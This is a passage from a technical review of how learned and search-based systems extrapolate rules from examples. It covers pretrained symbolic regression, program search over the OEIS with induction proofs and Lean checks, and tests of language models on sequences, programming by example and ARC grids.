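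*Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from physics. The force on a charge q in an electric field E is qE. E2E, given points from a small part of its familiar range, returned 1.01qE + 0.002q⁴ + 0.002E³. This formula gives 1.014 at q = E = 1, where the true value is 1, but 212,100 at q = E = 100, where the true value is 10,000.

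Voigt and colleagues also tested how informative a good fit is about E2E's formulas. They measured fit with the standard R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean. A perfect formula scores 1, and a formula that always returns the mean scores 0. They took the formula that E2E had written for one two-variable problem, kept its form, and refitted its 12 constants to the other two-variable problems in a set of physics formulas. The average R² was 0.989, so a single form could fit almost all of them. An ordinary cubic polynomial with ten constants did slightly better, at 0.996. On problems with four variables, a refitted E2E formula scored only 0.679.

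E2E recovered none of the 144 benchmark formulas exactly, even with inputs from its training range. TPSR, which uses E2E's token probabilities to guide a tree search, recovered 35%. It scores complete formulas by how closely they fit the data, with a bonus for brevity. E2E's probabilities could therefore guide a search to some of the formulas that its usual decoding missed.

Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers*, measure how far such formulas can be trusted. They take the range of the shown inputs, shift it by k times its own width, and compute R² on 10,000 points there. The score ρ_k is the fraction of tasks on which R² is at least 0.99. If the shown inputs lie between 1 and 5, then k = 0 tests new points in the same range, k = 1 tests points between 5 and 9, and k = 128 tests points between 513 and 517. (If the true formula is undefined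 in the shifted range, they hold back some of the variables.)

A small error in a formula can produce a very low score on the far test. Suppose the true formula is x and a method returns 1.01x. Its R² is above 0.999 between 1 and 5 but about −19 between 513 and 517, because the error there is about 5 while the true values still vary by only 4.

On 99 physics formulas without noise, TPSR with E2E scored 0.97 at k = 0 but 0.38 at k = 128. Wang and colleagues' transformer scored 0.57 at k = 128, which they attribute to the formulas they trained it on.

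E2E's generator adds adjustable constants throughout a formula. It turns v₁v₂ into c₀ + c₁v₁v₂, and sin(v₁) into c₀ + sin(c₁ + c₂v₁). A network trained on these formulas learns to write answers in the same form, so the optimizer has to adjust more constants than the true formula needs. Wang and colleagues leave these constants out. They also simplify every training formula by collecting like terms, cancelling operations that undo each other and sorting what remains into a fixed order, so that x + 3 + x becomes 2x + 3.

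To separate the effects of the two changes, Wang and colleagues trained four networks, covering every combination of with or without added constants and with or without simplification. Each had 89 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and trained on 120 million examples. The network trained on simplified formulas without added constants had the highest ρ_k on both sets of test formulas. This comparison is better evidence about training data than the one with E2E, because the four networks are the same size, while Wang and colleagues' main model, at about 145 million parameters, is larger than E2E.

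The ablation doesn't show why the change helped. Wang and colleagues suggest that their training formulas may resemble real physics formulas more closely than earlier ones. If so, the network extrapolates better because its prior is closer to the test set, and the gain might disappear on other kinds of formulas.

d'Ascoli and colleagues had also tried simplifying their training formulas. The training loss fell, but accuracy on new sequences did not improve. A likely reason for the difference is that their model writes its constants itself. Simplification changed how it wrote a rule without changing which rules the generator produced, and the test counted every correct way of writing a rule. In Wang and colleagues' system an optimizer fits the constants afterwards, so the way a formula is written determines how much freedom the optimizer has to overfit.

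Wang and colleagues then added TPSR's tree search to their own transformer, and its scores got worse. TPSR's reward is 1/(1 + error) + λe^(−size/200), where the error is the normalized squared error on the shown points and λ sets the weight of the brevity bonus. An extra term such as 0.002q⁴ can raise the reward by slightly lowering this error, even if it makes the formula less accurate elsewhere. The bonus does little to prevent this, since growing a formula from 10 symbols to 20 reduces the bonus by less than 0.05λ. Wang and colleagues suspect that the scores fell because the reward favors close fit over compactness. But the scores also fell at k = 0, where a close fit should help, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

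Search methods that don't train in advance can extrapolate better if they have more time. PySR, for example, repeatedly alters and recombines formulas and keeps those that do well on the shown points. These were the scores at k = 128 on the same 99 formulas:

| Method | ρ_128 | Time per formula |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' transformer | 0.57 | 11 seconds |
| PySR, one-minute budget | 0.62 | 1.3 minutes |
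| PySR, 30-minute budget | 0.78 | 14 minutes |
| AI Feynman, a search method built for physics | 0.69 | 7.5 hours |

AI Feynman's lead depends on clean data. When the shown outputs contained 1% noise, its score fell to 0.33, while the transformer, which Wang and colleagues had also trained on noisy examples, stayed at 0.58. PySR, given 30 minutes to run, still led at 0.67.

### Shown points from an unfamiliar range

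Voigt and colleagues moved the shown points away from the training data, rather than moving the test points away from the shown points. They gave each method 255 points per formula, taken from the range the method had trained on, from a smaller region inside it, or from a region entirely outside it. The table gives the share of the 144 formulas that each method recovered exactly. NeSymReS is another transformer pretrained on generated formulas.

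| Method | Training range | Smaller region inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeSymReS | 31% | 24% | 4% |
| TPSR with E2E | 35% | 32% | 6% |
| PySR | 45% | 44% | 40% |

The target formulas were the same in every column, so the rates for NeSymReS and TPSR fell because of where the points lay. PySR had no training range for the points to fall outside, and its rate changed little. When Voigt and colleagues shifted or rescaled the inputs for y = x², very small changes were enough to make NeSymReS miss even this simple formula, which it had found before.

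Wang and colleagues' transformer has the same weakness. Its training inputs lay in a narrow range around zero. They tested it on 129 further formulas with physically realistic inputs, such as temperatures between 273 and 543. It solved 17% of the tasks on new points within the range of the examples and 6% on points outside that range. PySR solved 65% and 26% when given ten seconds, and 99% and 70% when given 30 minutes.

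Rescaling can recover part of the loss. The transformer receives standardized inputs, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When Wang and colleagues also treated its answer as a formula in those standardized inputs, the scores rose to 57% and 19%. In materials science, where the inputs were furthest from the training range, the score rose from 26% to 84%. But the resulting formula includes the mean and spread of the shown points as constants, which are wrong in other ranges. On the earlier physics formulas with 10% noise, this variant scored 0.89 at k = 0 and less than 0.05 at k = 128.

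An unfamiliar input range can't be the only cause. The physics tasks in this set have inputs between −1.3 and 1.3, which is close to the training data. The transformer still solved just 9% of them without rescaling and 33% with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that search methods also benefit from revising a formula many times, while the transformer has to write the whole formula in one pass.

Researchers disagree about whether more varied training data would fix this. d'Ascoli and colleagues call a wider range of starting values an easy fix, and Wang and colleagues plan to draw training inputs from ranges that span several orders of magnitude. Voigt and colleagues doubt that larger or more diverse training sets will be enough, and want to change the models themselves. They argue that the networks match the shape of a cloud of points to shapes from their training data, without learning how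 formulas are built from parts. The four-network comparison shows that the form of the training formulas can matter when the number of examples is held fixed, but it doesn't test a wider range of inputs.

### Eight repetitions but not nine

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found a sharper boundary in a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in *Nature* in 2023. The network learns small invented languages. Its input gives several nonsense phrases with their meanings, shown as rows of colored discs, and then a new phrase to translate. If "dax" means a red disc and "dax blicket" means three red discs, then "blicket" means "repeat three times", and the network should apply it to other words. Lake and Baroni trained the network on many such languages, a method called meta-learning. At test time its weights stay fixed,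 and it must work out each new language from the examples in its input, much as a large language model does with examples in a prompt.

In the training languages, every word of this kind produced between two and eight discs. Goodale and Mascarenhas changed only the number of repetitions in the test language. The network could learn to repeat an item two to eight times, but not nine. It also failed when the word meant "repeat once", which only requires returning the item unchanged, so answer length can't explain both failures. From two to eight repetitions, accuracy fell as the number rose, but longer outputs had also been rarer in training.

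This resembles the effect of a zero prior, but the network also failed at a simpler task. Goodale and Mascarenhas asked it to translate a phrase whose translation was already among the examples, so it only had to copy the answer. It still failed when the rule fell outside the range from two to eight. Choosing the wrong rule can't fully explain that error, because copying doesn't require inferring a rule. The training data apparently limited what the network could carry out as well as what it could infer.

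They also trained new networks with different distributions of output lengths. Leaving out rules of length four made a network unreliable at four repetitions, even though its training data included both shorter and longer rules. A network trained with all lengths from two to eight equally common struggled to generalize at all. If accuracy depended only on frequency, this change should have helped with the longer outputs. The mix of training examples therefore affects whether a network learns a usable general procedure, as well as how common each length is.

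Goodale and Mascarenhas expect people to have no trouble with the missing length, but they didn't test this. Their results cover only one architecture and one training method, so they don't show that every network would fail to generalize beyond its training range.

### From generated data to web text

A language model trained to predict the next token of web text uses the same cross-entropy loss, with the preceding text in place of x. Training pushes its predictions towards the frequencies with which different continuations follow that text. The argument from the two-rule generator therefore applies here too, but it is much harder to test, because nobody set the frequencies in web text or knows what they are, and retraining a large model on text with different frequencies would be extremely expensive.

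The small experiments are informative because researchers control the rules, the inputs and the training data, but that control also limits how far the results apply to general-purpose models. The four networks that Wang and colleagues compared have 89 million parameters each, while the smallest general-purpose model in their study has eight billion. The small networks can't process language, so they can't use a hint about where a list came from. A general-purpose model can use the information that the numbers count regions in a circle, which changes the relative odds of 31 and 32. Its training data may also include the same sequence and its explanation. Many models are trained further after next-token prediction, with objectives that reward correct answers instead of likely text.

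Researchers cannot control the text on the web, so they have compared common tasks with rare ones. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models would do better when the task, the input or the correct output was more probable, even when only one answer was correct. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) connects this result to a Bayesian analysis of next-token prediction.

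McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) followed up with *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, which tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model with additional training to solve problems step by step. The model still did better when the answer was more probable. On the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Task frequency mattered less than it had for earlier models, and o1-preview did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks.

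Harder examples brought back some of the difference between common and rare versions of a task. Sorting words into alphabetical order is more common in web text than sorting them into reverse order. o1-preview did both well until McCoy and colleagues gave it lists in which every word began with "i", and then it did substantially better on alphabetical order. A cipher that shifts letters by 13 places is more common than one that shifts them by 12, and accuracy on the two differed only when the answers were less likely. The model sometimes used more tokens on the rare version even when accuracy was nearly the same. It made acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but the second task took far more tokens.

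The instructions in all of these tasks state the rule, so the results show that frequency in training can affect how well a model carries out a known rule. They are only indirect evidence about which rule it would choose for an ambiguous list. If a model returns a program, an interpreter executes the rule, but the model still has to choose and write it. The models in these two studies are also old. o1-preview dates from September 2024, and because it did better than GPT-4 on rare tasks, newer models may not have the same weaknesses.

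In one comparison, Wang and colleagues used a newer model, Gemini-3.5-flash, inside LLM-SR, a search in which a language model proposes formulas and revises them according to their errors. On 111 physics formulas, this combination had the highest score of any method at every shift from k = 2 upwards. At k = 128 it scored 0.61, against 0.50 for PySR given 30 minutes and 0.47 for their own transformer. It took about 2.2 hours per formula, and the cost limited them to a single run without noise. Gemini's training on web text may have given it a prior that suits physics, but the repeated search may account for some of the result, and a single run can't separate the two effects.

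## Program searches across the encyclopedia of integer sequences

A network can also learn from its own successful searches. *Alien Coding* (Gauthier, Olšák and Urban, 2023) describes a system that began with random programs and learned from the ones that matched an OEIS sequence. After 190 rounds it had found programs for 78,118 sequences, without training on code written by people. Each program reproduces every term listed in the OEIS entry. Because an interpreter runs the program, an error in a later term means that the program's rule is wrong.

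### The self-learning loop

The programs use the same 14-token language as the 2022 search by Gauthier and Urban. In each round after the first, a neural network of a type developed for translation takes the digits of a sequence and generates programs for it. Beam search keeps 240 candidate programs per sequence, or about 84 million for the 351,663 sequences in the catalogue. The first round has no trained network, so the system assembles programs at random, and these matched 3,771 sequences.

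A checker then runs each candidate program at positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, within a time limit. It stores the catalogue as a tree in which sequences that start with the same terms share a branch, and it follows the branch that matches the program's output. This compares the program with the whole catalogue at once, so a program the network wrote for one sequence can solve another.

For each solved sequence, the system keeps the smallest program, measured in tokens, and the fastest, measured by the estimated number of processor instructions needed to produce the listed terms. Gauthier and colleagues keep fast programs because a short program can be too slow to check on a long sequence. One program for the primes had 25 tokens and took 515,990 time units. The search later found one with 33 tokens that took 98,390 units, and another with 23 tokens that took 519,654. The old program was then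 neither the smallest nor the fastest, so the system dropped it from the training data.

Finally, the network trains on the retained programs, each paired with its sequence, and the next round begins. The network's prior therefore depends on what is in the catalogue and on which programs the system keeps. In 2022, Gauthier and Urban's system kept only the smallest program for each sequence. To test that choice, they ran a version that kept a random matching program instead. It had solved 8,796 sequences after four rounds of training, while three ordinary runs had solved between 9,747 and 10,139. Keeping small programs therefore helped the search find matching programs for more sequences, but the experiment didn't test whether those programs extrapolate.

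### Factorial as an example

The factorial of n is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. In the system's language it is `loop(x*y, x, 1)`, which starts with the value 1 and updates it x times. Inside the update, x stands for the current value and y for the number of the step. The network writes each operator before its arguments and the arguments in reverse order, with one letter per token:

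| Letter | J | B | K | F | L | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | loop | 1 | x | × | y | x |
| Role | operator | starting value | number of steps | multiply | step number | current value |

The same program in Python is:

```python
def factorial(n):
    x = 1
    for y in range(1, n + 1):
        x = x * y
    return x
```

At position 4, the value starts at 1 and becomes 1, 2, 6 and then 24. The outputs for positions 0 to 4 are 1, 1, 2, 6, 24. Many sequences begin 1, 1, 2, including the Catalan numbers, which continue with 5 and 14. The fourth output, 6, therefore takes the checker onto a different branch from the Catalan numbers. If the program matches every remaining term in the factorial entry, it counts as a solution. If no known program is smaller or faster, the terms and the six letters become a training example.

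The network can then reuse the pattern. For example, the product 2 × 4 × 6 × … × 2n is `loop(2*(x*y), x, 1)`, which needs only two more tokens.

### A hundred later terms

For 40,577 of the 78,118 solved sequences, the OEIS has a b-file with at least 100 terms beyond those in the entry. Gauthier and colleagues ran the smallest and the fastest program for each of these sequences on the next 100 terms. The table gives their results, with the last two rows calculated from their percentages:

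| | Smallest program | Fastest program |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences tested | 40,577 | 40,577 |
| Timed out | 14,701 | 11,056 |
| Finished | 25,876 | 29,521 |
| Share of finished programs with all 100 terms right | 90.57% | 77.51% |
| Number right | about 23,440 | about 22,880 |
| Number wrong | about 2,440 | about 6,640 |

(The results paragraph in *Alien Coding* has "slow" where it should have "small". The introduction to the same paper makes the meaning clear, since it reports that the smallest solutions generalize better.)

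Most OEIS entries list between 20 and 50 terms, so these programs usually had to fit more terms than the models in earlier experiments were shown. Even so, more than a fifth of the fast programs that finished gave a wrong term within the next 100. The programs from Gauthier and Urban's 2022 system, which kept only the smallest ones, did about as well as the small programs here. More than 92% of the 12,639 programs they checked matched all 100 later terms.

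A common error was to use an approximation to a constant such as π. Suppose the term at position n is the whole part of nπ, so the sequence begins 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 25. The language has only whole numbers, but a program can multiply by a fraction and round down. The fraction 22/7 doesn't fit, because it gives 22 instead of 21 at n = 7. The fraction 355/113 first fails at n = 113, where it gives 355 instead of 354. If the entry lists 70 terms, the program fits all of them, but the check on the next 100 will reveal the error.

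Selecting for speed can also favor programs that do too little work. One sequence the system solved early is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its programs take the position x and subtract 1, then 2, then 3, for as long as the result stays at zero or above. At x = 8 this leaves 8 − 1 − 2 − 3 = 2. The number of subtractions grows roughly like the square root of 2x, but a loop in this language must have its number of steps set before it starts. So the system learned to use simple upper bounds, such as 4 + x div 9, where `div` is division rounded down. Gauthier and colleagues found more than 80 such bounds in the generated programs, some of which allowed too few steps.

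Changing the 9 to 10 in the bound 4 + x div 9 shows how this can happen. The original bound always allows enough steps. The new one never adds a step and sometimes removes one, so the program runs slightly faster. It still gives the right answer for x = 0 to 27, but at x = 28 it stops one subtraction early and returns 7 instead of 0. If an entry listed only those 28 terms, choosing the fastest program would mean choosing the wrong one. The two programs would tie on size, because 10 takes as many tokens to write as 9. Gauthier and colleagues don't measure how many of the 6,640 failures have a similar cause.

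### How far the comparison can be trusted

The results suggest that fitting programs chosen for small size extrapolate more often than those chosen for speed, as one would expect from Solomonoff's prior. But the two percentages cover different sets of sequences, because 36% of the small programs and 27% of the fast ones timed out. The system also counts a program as timed out if it produces a number of 2^1025 or more, so fast-growing sequences are more likely to be excluded. Of the original 40,577 sequences, the check confirmed the small program for 58% and the fast program for 56%, so the large gap appears only when timeouts are left out.

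A rough calculation can correct for this, assuming that the small program timed out wherever the fast one did. Both programs then finished on 25,876 sequences, and the fast program alone finished on another 3,645. Even if the fast program was wrong on all of those extra sequences, about 2,990 of its failures would be among the 25,876. Its failure rate on those shared sequences would then be at least 11.6%, against 9.4% for the small programs. The small programs would therefore still fail less often, though perhaps by only two percentage points.

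The assumption is reasonable because the fast program is at least as fast as the small one on the listed terms, but it could be slower on later ones. A comparison restricted to sequences where both programs finished would settle this, but *Alien Coding* doesn't report one.

The rates also depend on what is in the encyclopedia. People submit sequences because they find the definitions interesting, and such definitions often have short programs. A collection of lists from measurements or from deliberately misleading puzzles could give very different results. The check also leaves out the roughly 273,500 sequences for which the system found no program, so 90.57% is not the chance of getting the right program for an arbitrary OEIS entry.

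### Comparing two programs that fit

Comparing two programs for the same sequence can reveal an error even when nobody knows the later terms. In *A Mathematical Benchmark for Inductive Theorem Provers*, Gauthier, Brown and colleagues (2023) took the smallest and the fastest program for each of the 45,691 sequences solved in another run of the loop. The two programs differed for 34,171 sequences. Removing duplicates left 32,124 pairs. The programs in each pair agreed on all the listed terms.

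For entries with fewer than 100 terms, the researchers ran both programs on the first 100 positions and removed the 2,437 pairs (7.6%) whose outputs differed. Each position where the outputs differ is a distinguishing input, and if the sequence has a term there, at least one of the programs must be wrong. The comparison doesn't show which one, and it can't detect errors that both programs share. Shared errors are a real risk because both programs come from the same search and the network learns from both kinds.

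Of the 29,687 pairs left, 5,435 reached a limit on time or size before the programs had produced all 100 values. Gauthier and colleagues kept these pairs if the values computed by then agreed. Agreement at all positions was still a conjecture for all 29,687 pairs, and the researchers turned these conjectures into a test for automated theorem provers.

### Proofs that cover every position

A theorem prover can use induction to prove agreement at infinitely many positions. It shows that the claim holds at position 0, and that if it holds at any position n, it also holds at n + 1.

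The triangular numbers 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 provide a simple case. The smallest program adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, while the fastest computes (n² + n) div 2. Both return 0 at n = 0. If the loop gives (n² + n)/2 at position n, then at the next position it adds n + 1, and the total is

(n² + n)/2 + (n + 1) = ((n + 1)² + (n + 1))/2

This is the fast program's value at n + 1, so the two agree everywhere.

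Gauthier and colleagues used several filters to pick out 16,197 pairs that probably needed induction. Three provers, with 60 seconds per attempt, proved 2,686 of these, or about 17%. The provers established agreement even for 212 of the 5,435 pairs where testing had hit a limit, mostly because the values grew too large to compute. One of these pairs computes the product 2 × 4 × 6 × … × 2n from the factorial example, which the faster program calculates as 2^n times the factorial of n.

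In *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch*, Gauthier and Urban (2025) built a second self-learning loop to help with these proofs. The hard part is often finding the right statement to prove by induction. Their network takes a pair of programs and generates candidate statements about the loops inside them, and the prover Z3 has 200 milliseconds to complete the proof with each set of candidates. The system keeps the shortest set that works for each pair and retrains the network on the results.

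One of its successes shows why the choice of statement to prove matters. The small program starts with 1 and adds 2, 4, 6 and so on, for x² steps. The fast program computes x⁴ + x² + 1. Induction on x is awkward because going from x to x + 1 adds 2x + 1 steps to the loop. The system instead generated the statement that the loop's value after any number of steps k is k² + k + 1. This is easy to prove by induction on k because increasing k by 1 adds just one step. Setting k to x² then gives the fast program's formula.

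The loop proved 5,565 of the 16,197 pairs equal, or 34%. Provers given induction rules that Gauthier and Urban chose by hand proved 5,079, and the two approaches together proved 6,351, or 39%. The other 9,846 pairs remain unproved. Some of them may differ at an untested position, and others may be equal but too hard for the provers. The proofs apply only where both programs return a value, since some programs in this language can run forever.

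### Equal programs can share the same wrong rule

A proof that two programs agree doesn't show that either computes the intended sequence. The circle problem makes this easy to see. These two formulas both give 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 for the first five positions:

- 1 + C(n, 2) + C(n, 4)
- C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + C(n−1, 2) + C(n−1, 3) + C(n−1, 4)

The two formulas are equal for every n because each number in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it. C(n, 2) is therefore C(n−1, 1) + C(n−1, 2), and C(n, 4) is C(n−1, 3) + C(n−1, 4). But if the five terms came from the powers of two, both formulas are wrong at position 6, where they give 31 instead of 32. The proof shows that the programs agree with each other, but the five terms are still the only evidence that either one computes the intended sequence.

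In one such case in the benchmark, a single pair of programs covers two OEIS entries, the Fibonacci numbers and A077373. The prover CVC5 showed that the two programs agree at every position. If the two entries' definitions give different values anywhere, both programs must be wrong for at least one entry, even though the proof is correct.

Proving that two programs are equal is much more useful when one is known to be correct, because the other must then be correct too. Gauthier and Urban give this as a reason for their work on proofs. A proof that a new program for the primes matches an established one would rule out errors such as accepting 341 as prime.

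The first proof still has to start from the definition. Gauthier and Urban gave such a proof by hand in 2022 for a program that returns 1 if x + 1 is prime and 0 otherwise. The program multiplies x by the factorial of x, takes the remainder on division by x + 1, and then takes the remainder on division by 2. If x + 1 is a prime p, the factorial of p − 1 leaves the same remainder as −1 on division by p, by Wilson's theorem. So does p − 1 itself, so the product leaves 1. If x + 1 is composite and greater than 4, it divides the factorial and the remainder is 0. If x + 1 is 4, the product is 18, which leaves 2 on division by 4 and then 0 on division by 2. The program therefore extrapolates to every position.

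### Checking the programs in Lean

Writing the definitions in a formal language would let software check such proofs. Moreira and Stubbs are building Sequencelib for this purpose in Lean, a programming language that can also express mathematical statements and verify proofs of them. They began with the 27,987 programs that Gauthier and Urban had found in 2022. Their software translated the programs into Lean and compared each program's output with every term in its OEIS entry. If the sequence had a b-file, the software also checked 100 random values from that file. It rejected a program if any value differed.

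| Result | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 25,457 | 91.0% |
| Rejected for a wrong value | 2,462 | 8.8% |
| Skipped because the sequence starts at a negative position | 65 | 0.2% |
| Timed out | 3 | less than 0.1% |

All of these programs matched the listed terms in 2022, so most of the mismatches probably come from the b-files. Moreira and Stubbs don't say how many do, and some could come from the translation or from later changes to OEIS entries. The rejection rate is close to the 9.4% failure rate for small programs in *Alien Coding*, but the two tests can catch different errors. For example, a program that computes the whole part of nπ using 355/113 for π is wrong at only 88 of the first 10,000 positions. A random sample of 100 of the 10,000 positions would miss all 88 errors about 41% of the time, while a check of the 100 terms after the first 70 would always include the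 first error, at n = 113. A random sample is better at finding errors that start much later and then persist.

Lean also proved more than 1.6 million theorems about the values of the accepted programs. Each theorem gives the value at a single position, for example, that the program for powers of two returns 8 at position 3. The theorems guarantee that the Lean program returns those values, but in this first run they cover at most 100 positions per sequence.

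Sequencelib can also hold theorems that two definitions of a sequence agree at every position. Its entry for the number of groups (a basic structure in algebra) of each size has one definition that counts the groups directly and another that counts them inside a larger, well-understood group, along with a proof that the counts are always equal. Similarly, someone could write an OEIS entry's English definition in Lean and then prove that the program the search found for that entry matches it at every position.

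Moreira and Stubbs plan to automate both steps. They think current language models may be able to translate the definitions of 100,000 or more sequences, and they will test each translation against the known terms. Like any finite check, this test can miss errors, because a mistranslated definition can also match the known terms. Even with a complete proof, a person would have to read the Lean definition and judge whether it means the same as the English one.

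## Tests of general-purpose language models

The systems that searched the encyclopedia received only numbers. Researchers can also give a general-purpose language model a description of a sequence or instructions for computing it, which helps them separate the possible causes of a wrong answer. If the prompt contains only examples, the model has to choose a rule. A description mostly determines the rule, but the model still has to turn it into working code. If the prompt gives the procedure, the model only has to carry it out.

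### One list with two valid continuations

Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, gave OpenAI's models of that time short lists that fit more than one rule. The rules came from a set of 197 Python functions, which the prompt described. One list, 7, 11, 15, continues with 19 under the rule 4x + 3 but with 15 under `(3*x) | 3`. The operation `| 3` sets the last two binary digits of a number to 1, which rounds the number up to the nearest one that is 3 more than a multiple of 4.

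| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x + 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 23 | 27 |
| 3x | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| 3x after rounding up | 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 19 |

The second rule produces 7, 11, 15 only when x starts at 2. Both rules fit because the list doesn't include the position of its first term. If the prompt had put 7 at x = 1, only 4x + 3 would fit.

Bartsch and colleagues asked models for the next number in a list and for the function behind it in separate prompts, then checked whether the function produced both the list and the number. GPT-4's two answers matched 82% of the time on average, and those of the older text-davinci-003 matched 67%. Picking at random among the valid answers in each prompt would have given about 15% and 9%. Each model therefore tended to prefer the same rule in both prompts, though not necessarily the intended one. A model that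 always chose 15 and the rounding rule would be consistent but wrong whenever the list came from 4x + 3.

For text-davinci-003, the researchers could also look beyond the preferred answer, because they could see the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. The other valid continuations usually ranked above every invalid one. When the model had to pick a function from a list of options, valid alternatives ranked that high at most 30% of the time.

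On lists with only one valid continuation, GPT-4 gave the right next number 79% of the time but the right function only 59% of the time. Similarly, d'Ascoli and colleagues' numeric model did better than their symbolic model on OEIS sequences. Part of GPT-4's gap may come from the scoring, though, which required the function to match the original exactly.

Those models are now three years old. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on generated lists with repeating patterns of addition, subtraction and multiplication. Qwen3-30B predicted the next number correctly 81.0% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 55.3%. They also trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on worked solutions to 4,300 problems from the same generator. Its accuracy on new problems rose by up to 46 percentage points, so the training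 distribution matters for general-purpose models too. However, the test checks only the next number in each list.

### Writing a program from examples

Many people outside research already use programming by example. If someone types "New York" next to "NY" in a spreadsheet and "California" next to "CA", Microsoft Excel's FlashFill tries to infer the rule and complete the column. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) tested whether language models can do such tasks by writing Python.

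Li and Ellis's system samples many candidate programs, runs them on the examples, discards those that don't fit and picks one of the rest at random. Existing models did poorly at this, so Li and Ellis trained DeepSeekCoder, an open model for code, on more problems of this kind. They started with a small set of problems, used a language model to write similar programs and inputs, and ran the programs to get the outputs. The starting problems therefore shape the model's prior, much as the generator does for a small network.

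On text-editing problems, the larger version of the trained model returned a program that passed every held-out test 82% of the time. On 88% of the problems, at least one of its samples was a correct program. Picking at random among the programs that fit the examples therefore caused failures on six percent of the problems, about a third of all the failures. On the other 12%, none of the samples was correct, so no way of choosing among them could have helped.

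The model almost never wrote a correct program on the first try. It needed tens or hundreds of samples, as one would expect if it gave the correct program a small probability. A program with a probability of 1 in 200, for example, takes 200 samples on average to appear. Li and Ellis found that the probability the model gave a program after seeing the examples predicted the computing time needed to find it better than the program's length did. Unlike a search that tries short programs first, a model can easily find a long program if the examples make it likely.

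The spreadsheet example also shows that a lookup table can extrapolate. Given NY, CA and AK with their full names, the model wrote a table of states that included Alabama, which was not among the examples. The table works for new inputs because the model filled it in from its knowledge of the world. A table that only repeats the shown terms of a sequence does not contain the later ones.

Performance fell when the test problems differed from the training problems. A smaller version of the model solved 76% of a difficult set of text-editing problems when its training data was generated from that set, and 59% when the data was generated from an easier set. Li and Ellis then added the programs the model found for the new problems to its training data, as the self-learning loop of Gauthier and colleagues does. This raised the share of problems solved by around ten percentage points or more in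 each area they tested. In the graphics tests, where they looked at individual problems, the model still couldn't solve those that were very different from the ones it could already solve.

### Rules for colored grids

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, uses grids instead of numbers. Each task provides a few input grids with their outputs, and the solver must produce the output for a new input. Tasks have an average of 3.3 examples and usually one test grid, according to *MADIL* (2025). Grids have up to 30 rows and columns, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

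In one task, the output contains four copies of the input, each turned a quarter-turn further clockwise than the one before. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reconstructs programs that reproduce people's wrong answers to it, and one of these reflects the copies instead of rotating them. Two small grids, with numbers for colors, show when the examples can separate the two operations:

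| Input (top row / bottom row) | Quarter-turn clockwise | Mirror image, left to right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 / 2 3 | 2 1 / 3 2 | 2 1 / 3 2 |
| 1 2 / 3 4 | 3 1 / 4 2 | 2 1 / 4 3 |

The first grid is symmetric about its diagonal, so both operations give the same result. The second grid is a distinguishing input.

A solver can infer a program and run it on the test grid, or it can predict the output grid directly. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024) calls the first approach induction and the second transduction. They correspond, respectively, to the symbolic and numeric models for sequences.

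In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five recent models on both predicting output grids and writing programs to produce them. They ran each model twice on each of 400 public ARC tasks and 50 new ones they made by hand. A predicted grid only had to match the single test output, while a program had to work on the examples, the test grid and many further grids, including 50 from a generator written for the task. The programs passed on 57% to 79% of the public tasks, depending on the model, but on only 6% to 25% of the new ones. About 85% of the failed programs ran but returned a wrong grid.

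Beger and colleagues don't report how many programs fit every example and then fail the test grid. Their data do allow a similar calculation one step later. One of their analyses covers only programs that passed all the examples and the test grid, and its totals show how many such programs there were. Subtracting the programs that also passed every further grid leaves the ones that failed only there:

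| Model | Public tasks: passed examples and test grid | Failed a further grid | New tasks: passed examples and test grid | Failed a further grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 639 | 50 | 22 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 672 | 38 | 20 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 591 | 57 | 60 | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 543 | 27 | 16 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 504 | 51 | 10 | 4 |
| All five | 2,949 | 223 (8%) | 128 | 61 (48%) |

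(The counts are approximate. Each model had 800 attempts at the public tasks and 100 at the new ones.)

An ordinary ARC test would have accepted all of these programs. When tested on more grids of the same kind, about one in thirteen of the programs for public tasks failed, as did nearly half of those for new tasks. The public tasks may be easier partly because the models have seen them before, since at least some leading models were trained on them. The figure for new tasks is based on only 128 programs, nearly half of them written by Claude.

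Some of these failures may be unavoidable, because the examples may not determine how the rule extends. In one public task, every row of a 3 × 3 grid has one gray cell, and its position determines the row's new color. One research group's generator for this task kept the 3 × 3 grids, while another group's allowed wider grids, divided each row into three regions and chose the color by region. Both rules fit the examples, but Beger and colleagues argue that a solver would have little reason to guess the second. They used the narrower kind of generator for their main results. When they tested the programs for the public tasks on grids from the broader generators, about 3% passed.

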